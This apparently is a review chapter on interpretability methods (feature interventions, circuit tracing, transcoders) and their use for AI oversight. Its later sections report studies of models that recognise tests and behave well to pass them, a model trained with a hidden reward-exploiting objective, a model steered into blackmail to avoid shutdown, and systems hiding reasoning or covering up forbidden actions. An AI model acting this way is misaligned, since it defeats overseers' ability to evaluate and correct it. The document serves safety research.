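Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that change part of it to see what happens. The table shows three such changes to review A, which has a warmth of 2 and a formality of 1. Review B has a warmth of 1 and a formality of 3.

| Change to review A | Score after changing warmth | Score after changing formality |
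|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the feature (set it to 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Amplify it to 30, ten times its usual maximum | 30 | 27 |
| Swap in review B's value | 1 | 2 |

Removing a feature tests whether the output depends on it for a given input, while amplifying it shows only that later layers can respond to it. Here amplification makes formality look nearly as important as warmth, because the amplified value of 30 is far outside the range that ordinary reviews produce. The same doubt applies to the results Templeton and colleagues got by amplifying a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

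A swap usually gives better evidence of how the model uses a feature, because it keeps the feature within its normal range and lets researchers predict a particular answer. But the swapped value may not fit the rest of the input. Text about Dallas doesn't normally activate features for California, so the model may handle the combination in a way it never handles real text.

Removing a feature can also fail to reveal that the model uses it. Suppose the review network had a backup that added max(0, 2 − warmth) to the score. For review A, the backup normally adds nothing, but it adds 2 when warmth drops to 0, so the score stays the same. Warmth then appears to be unused, like formality. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in language models by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who removed attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and found that later components partly compensated,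 by an amount that varied between inputs. If researchers suspect a backup, they can hold the later components at their original values while they remove the feature, which would make the review network's score fall to 0.

### From single features to a circuit

A feature circuit is a set of features and the links through which they affect one another and the output. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding such circuits on one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it roughly as follows:

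1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and leave the attention layers alone. This gives a substitute model made mostly of sparse features.
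3. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values the original model computed. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token, as "error nodes".
4. They compute the links. With those values fixed, a link's strength is the activity of the source feature times a constant weight, and the links into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
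5. They discard the features and links that have little influence on the answer. The default settings remove about nine features in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. They group features with related meanings by hand.
7. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is active when its total input exceeds 2. It receives 1.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for capitals and 0.3 from an error node. The total is 2.5, so the feature is active. Without the Texas features, the total would be 1.5 and the feature would be inactive. Researchers can test this prediction in the original model.

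After step 3, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so this match is not evidence that the features are right. If the error node in the example supplied 2.2 of the 2.5, the match would be just as exact, but the graph would explain very little.

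### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

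The attribution graph contained two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in Claude itself, having chosen the labels and groups beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

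Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the method holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effects of one feature on another have to match the graph. Only the indirect effects and the final answer could have differed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on the model's answers, and "Sacramento" is strong evidence that Claude used some representation of the state. A weakness of the experiment is its strong intervention, which suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

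This was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Many of the failures involve attention, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the option marked B, but it didn't show the interesting part, which was how the model had picked out 1945.

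### A rhyme that smaller models did not plan

In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, which other researchers have tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and when Lindsey and colleagues changed them there, the rhyme changed. They took this as evidence of planning, though they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

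In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders. Changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. In six of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it worked one token earlier. Changing random features also had the largest effects near the end, so the position alone is weak evidence about planning.

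Jacopin then changed features at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples from one test, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later did not change. The features therefore had a strong causal effect, but they promoted the next word rather than storing a plan.

Jacopin had searched for features by the words they promote, which might have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. So he also ran a test without the transcoder, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when the activations weren't replaced. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the finding of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a much larger model. He also cites work by Hanna and Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in open models and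 argue that it emerges as models grow.

### How closely the substitute matches the original

A harder test is to run the substitute without error nodes, so that each layer's errors carry into the layers after it. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a transcoder of 10 million features. They used a varied set of prompts and excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

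The result depends a good deal on the prompts and on how much of the model researchers replace. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it tested only a small set of prompts for a few tasks. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

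A substitute can match the model's outputs without working the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, this time with the error nodes restored, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were slightly less faithful by this test. The links in a graph did better over short distances, predicting fairly well how much removing one feature would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

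The transcoder's design can also make the graph differ from the model's computation. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country blank, transcoders fitted to each layer separately showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another through successive layers. A cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the longer chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

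### What the dictionary leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. At least some of what it missed is probably structured, because Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries and Hindupur and colleagues' redesigned autoencoder both captured information that other dictionaries had missed. Neither result shows how much of the error is concepts and how much is closer to noise.

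The error also varies with the input. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that asked for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The error can therefore average about a fifth across prompts and still account for nearly everything on an unusual one.

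The size of the error also doesn't show how much it matters. If formality varied three times as widely as warmth in the review network, a dictionary with only a formality feature would explain 90% of the variance and contain nothing that affects the score. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a less extreme case in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a linear correction for the output. This reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently had little effect on the model's predictions.

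Olshausen's estimate that 85% of V1 was unexplained has the same limitation. It measures how much a model fails to predict, but not which of the missing parts matter. Unfamiliar input is a problem in both neuroscience and interpretability. Models of V1, for example, predicted its responses to films poorly.

The two gaps have different sources, though. Most of Olshausen's 85% came from neurons that electrodes had probably missed, a problem AI researchers don't have. AI researchers can also use error nodes to add the missing part back exactly, which nobody can do in V1. The tasks also differ, because V1 models predict responses from an image, whereas a transcoder starts from the model's own activations at each layer. Comparing the 21.7% error for Claude with the 27% of explainable variance that Du and colleagues' networks missed in mice would therefore be misleading. Running the whole substitute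 from the prompt alone is a closer parallel to the V1 task.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked which transcoder features correspond to something in the original layer. In 13 public transcoders, they found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but made up about half of the feature activity in late layers.

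They then compared how a small change in each input would alter each output in the transcoder and in the original layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

A more direct test came from addition, which earlier work had traced mainly to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other features that wrote to the same part of the activations had no strong effect.

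Many of the remaining features are readable. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how far the original model represents such features. The phrase features may be a real example of the formality feature, but the test covers only the immediate effect of small changes within one layer, so a later layer might still use a phrase that several neurons represent jointly.

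### Starting from the weights

Some researchers start from the model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training stores them there. Parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible used on each input. In the review network, the component that responds to formality would still be part of the sum, but the network would not need it to process any ordinary review.

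The earliest version needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used much smaller components, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

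Bushnaq and colleagues' method has to rule out decompositions that merely memorize the training texts. For every text, one could invent a component that produces the right output when it acts alone. Each text would then need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. The method therefore requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unneeded components is present. Components invented for other texts would fail this test because they would interfere with one another. During training, an automatic search looks for the combinations that change the output most.

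The finished decomposition had about 10,000 working components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. With only those components, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. The percentage for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary was similar, but that dictionary replaced the activations at only one point in a far larger model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how well the decomposition resisted further searches for damaging combinations of components. They measured the difference between two sets of predictions on a scale where identical sets score 0. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of components that the method labels unneeded therefore have drastic effects. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve the resistance but don't aim to make it complete, since a thorough enough search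 could exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One component was active where an emoticon was about to continue, and they changed its output so that the model would complete a colon as ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case. The edit is still useful evidence because they chose it based on their account of what the component does, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

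Another option is to train a network from the start with most of its weights at zero, so that each unit has few connections to trace. Barez and colleagues classify this weight-sparse training as a way to build interpretability into the model. It avoids fitting a substitute afterwards, but it produces a new network and doesn't by itself explain one already in use.

### What would show a feature's causal role

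An account of what a feature does must be falsifiable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for rhyme planning. The feature must predict the word before the model produces it, and it must causally affect that word.

In the Dallas example, certain features might represent the state, which later layers use to look up facts about it. Or the same features might only promote the names of cities in Texas. Either way, suppressing the features should make "Austin" less likely. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask for the state's governor as well as its capital. If the features represent the state, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change both answers, but not the answer to a question about Dallas itself, such as which football team plays there.

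The swap should work at strengths that the California features reach on ordinary text, and random features of the same strength should not have the same effect. Researchers would also have to account for the direct route from Dallas to Austin and for any later components that compensate for the swap. State features from a second dictionary, fitted from a different random start, should pass the same tests.

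## What dictionaries have added to the oversight of AI models

A feature can be useful to overseers even if nobody knows its causal role. A feature that was reliably active whenever a model deceived its users would make a good alarm even if it didn't cause the deception, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Overseers would need to know more to correct the model or to conclude that it never deceives.

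### Alarms, repairs and all-clears

Safety teams look inside models because outputs can mislead them. They want to detect deception, hidden aims and awareness of being tested, which can make a model behave better in a test than in use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an older, more ambitious goal of reverse engineering a model so fully that researchers could be sure it contains no deception.

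| Use | Claim that overseers need | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: raise an alarm when a feature is active | Correlation: the feature accompanies the behaviour, on unfamiliar inputs too | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Repair: change the feature to change the behaviour | Causal role: the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour | Features that look right but do something else; backups |
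| All-clear: conclude that the behaviour can't occur | Completeness: any computation that could produce it would have shown up | Anything the dictionary omits or the search overlooks |

In the restaurant-review network, the formality feature detects formal reviews well, but it is useless for repair because suppressing it doesn't change the score of any ordinary review. An auditor who studied only ordinary reviews might conclude that formality never matters, but a review with a formality of 8 would gain 3 points.

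### An audit for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a language model. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. It had therefore learned a general objective, to produce whatever reward models score highly.

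Four teams who didn't know the objective or how the model had been trained then searched it for anything concerning. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, and didn't find the objective.

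The experiment shows that features can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they contribute. The successful teams had both the training data and the autoencoder, so comparing them with the fourth team can't isolate the effect of the features. Four teams is a small sample. If each had a 50% chance of success, at least three would succeed 31% of the time. Every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the experiment couldn't measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

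Later work partly separates access to a model's internals from access to its training data, though it doesn't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair learns by reducing reconstruction error, but it encodes the activations as ordinary text instead of a sparse code. AI agents given these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them, and could succeed without the model's training data.

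Other tools of this kind have done less well. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, did not clearly help auditing agents. An auditing agent can also work from behaviour alone, so a fair test of any internal tool has to compare it with agents that only send prompts and read the answers.

### Assessments before release

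Developers have also used internal methods on models they were about to release. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests were measuring its ability to recognise them.

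Anthropic's researchers took the activations for a prompt about being in a test and subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user. The result was a steering vector, which can be added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it runs. When they subtracted it during the alignment tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases.

An intervention like this can cause bad behaviour by disrupting the model in general, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One control is to subtract random directions of the same size. If that left the rate of bad behaviour near zero, the 8% would be good evidence that the model had been behaving better because it was aware of being tested.

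Dictionary features played a smaller part in this assessment. In its system card for the model, a public report on safety testing, Anthropic compared activations from earlier and later in training and found that features related to fake or suspicious content were among those that had strengthened. This helped explain the 0%. But features suppressed the awareness no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts.

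In the 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although it didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques, because the autoencoders' training doesn't reward descriptions for being faithful to the model's computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a practical reason for moving to text, which is that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs had taught the company a great deal, but "they don't speak for themselves".

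### Detecting a concept that overseers can already name

Overseers who know which concept they want to detect can collect labelled examples and fit a linear probe, the obvious alternative to a dictionary feature. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to separate the examples that contain the concept from those that don't.

In a March 2025 report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared linear probes with sparse autoencoder features at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. The probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

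Probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes fitted to the original activations, so the reconstruction had evidently lost information about harmful intent. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap, so part of the problem was the choice of training text.

On the examples used for fitting, the best probe separates the classes at least as well as any single feature, because a feature's score before the threshold is a weighted sum of the activations, and a probe could use the same weights. A feature could do better only on new data. This mostly did not happen, although the DeepMind team had predicted it would, reasoning that a classifier built from a few readable features should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training examples.

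One task might be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared features with simple classifiers on 113 datasets. It concentrated on conditions that should favour features: few examples, very unequal class sizes, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. Features won on some datasets. But when the researchers had to choose a method for each dataset without seeing the test results, adding features to a toolkit of simple classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

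Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, one reason why a readable feature can be a poor detector. A general feature is inactive on some inputs because a narrower one is active in its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word is active instead. The sparseness penalty encourages this, just as it favoured a single feature for "blue square". A person who read the general feature's strongest examples would see only S words and would have no reason to suspect that the feature misses others.

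Monitoring many features at once makes false alarms more likely. If a team watches 1,000 features, and each independently has a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm in a given conversation, about 9.5% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one. Barez and colleagues still list sparse autoencoders beside probes as promising for monitoring, but they name false alarms, choosing among millions of features, and models that learn to hide suspicious activity as unsolved problems.

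In late 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested the neurons of open models as detectors of harmful text, without training a dictionary or using labels (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers fitted to labelled examples. Like the earlier comparisons, this suggests that methods using labels are hard to outperform when good labels exist.

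### Changing a behaviour

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a comparison that tested whether features can both detect concepts and steer a model. To test steering, they asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into the text, for 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0, so an answer that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction earns no credit.

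Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while amplifying an autoencoder feature scored about 0.2. Features were also worse than simple methods at detecting the concepts. The result is rather damaging because the researchers took the concepts from the labels of autoencoder features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

Dana Arad and colleagues replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that those labels described the text that activates a feature, while a repair depends on what the feature does. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the model's output, steering improved two- to threefold, which made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This reverses part of the AxBench conclusion, but it doesn't show that a readable label is enough to choose a feature for repair.

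A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that the usual labels for features can reveal little about what the features do. When Claude was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

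They then assembled ten groups of three to five such lookalikes. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features and scored each ranking from 0, if the effective feature came first, to 1, if it came last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
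| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the two standard descriptions, Opus did only slightly better than guessing. The test used ten groups of features chosen for their similarity, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises, but overseers will face it whenever several features seem to fit a worrying behaviour. The researchers met this problem with features for desperation, using a fictional scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the desperation features made it blackmail, and none of the other candidates had that effect. A team that monitored one of those others would be detecting text about desperation instead of the feature that can lead to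 blackmail.

Researchers can also use dictionaries to repair a model permanently. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method for removing a model's knowledge of a subject, such as biological toxins. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. PISCES expresses these vectors as sums of autoencoder features, gives negative values to the features for the unwanted subject, and writes the edited vectors back into the model. It cut the model's accuracy on the subject to near chance and did less damage to other knowledge than earlier methods.

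This is one of the better results for dictionaries, but low accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Barez and colleagues warn that certain prompts may still elicit some of it. Shone and Dunlap examined models treated with other methods meant to make them forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of those methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Google DeepMind got poor results when it used autoencoders for unlearning.

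### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Labelled examples help only once somebody has thought of the concept. In the auditing experiment, researchers would have had to guess that the objective concerned reward models before they could fit a probe for it. With a dictionary, they can look through a list of candidates without guessing first.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, finds sparse autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but says they work less well than probes and steering vectors for detecting or manipulating a concept researchers already have in mind. His team cites successful discoveries such as the hidden goal in the auditing experiment and the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

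The position fits the evidence and has a good logical basis. A dictionary used to search for hypotheses doesn't have to be complete, because one useful feature is enough. It doesn't have to be unique either. Another training run might have divided the activations differently, but either version might still have led the auditors to the right idea. They can then collect labelled examples, fit a probe, and test the idea on the model's behaviour.

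However, the case for discovery rests on fewer controlled comparisons than the case against features as detectors. Most of the success stories didn't include a matched team that had the same time and data but no dictionary. Barez and colleagues' recommendations also differ from Nanda's. For auditing, where they think the share of problems found matters most, they recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing, and don't list sparse autoencoders.

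### What laboratories now prioritise

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

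Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's words may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes its activations more important to examine. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what drove those decisions.

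Google DeepMind turned away from complete reverse engineering in 2025. It says it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, though it didn't consider them useless. It had spent months improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparseness without learning whether the features would help with anything, and it sees no sign that reconstruction error will go away. It now judges methods by their results on specific tasks and tries the simplest ones first.

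Both laboratories still study the inside of models and expect more from this work in the near term than they did before, but they no longer treat a full dictionary as a condition for progress. In a survey from November 2026, Barez and colleagues similarly recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several. They note that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

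Some researchers now question whether dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the neurons of modern models are readable without them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. They estimate that roughly 90% of these units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The hypothesis has attracted interest, and OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

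### How much an empty search proves

Dictionaries are least suited to ruling out harmful mechanisms in a model. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when there could be one in the other 70%.

How much a search that finds nothing tells us depends on how likely it was to find the computation if it existed. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a computation for deceiving its overseers, and the search never raises a false alarm.

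| Chance that the search would find the computation | Chance that it exists after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If a search has only a 30% chance of finding a computation that is present, finding nothing barely changes the original estimate that it is there. Repeating the search with five differently trained dictionaries would raise that chance to 83% if the searches were independent, but dictionaries of the same design miss some of the same concepts. Those with a simple threshold, for example, can all miss a concept that no flat boundary can isolate.

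Olshausen estimated that single electrodes miss more than half of V1's neurons, mostly because those neurons rarely fire. A physiologist who found no neuron for some pattern therefore had little reason to conclude that V1 contained none. Dictionaries are also biased towards common patterns. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with planted patterns, the autoencoders recovered almost none of the rare ones. If a model deceived people only in unusual circumstances, a dictionary would tend to miss the pattern behind the deception.

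Even if the information is in the dictionary, it may not be under a recognisable label. Many dictionaries can fit the same activations, so one training run might produce a feature for deception while another spreads the same information over several features with harmless descriptions. Barez and colleagues describe a team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing, although features outside that list contribute to deception. Researchers also use sparse substitutes for a model to trace its circuits, but finding no deception circuit in a substitute doesn't establish that the original model has none.

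Studying neurons instead of dictionary features would avoid two of these weaknesses. Neurons account for everything their layer computes, so there is no reconstruction error, and a given model has only one set of them. But in a model with a million neurons, 20,000 would still be unexplained even if people understood 98% of them, and a computation can be spread over many neurons that each look harmless.

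Even a thorough analysis does not guarantee the right account. Barez and colleagues describe studies of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One group of researchers explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Those networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model, and the researchers knew exactly what task each one performed.

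Barez and colleagues advise auditors to report what their search covered, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the most influential tenth of components. To turn such a statement into a probability, auditors would need to know how often their search succeeds. They could estimate this by repeating the auditing experiment with many different planted objectives, and by including clean models to count false alarms. The estimate would be most reliable for objectives similar to the planted ones, and an objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find.
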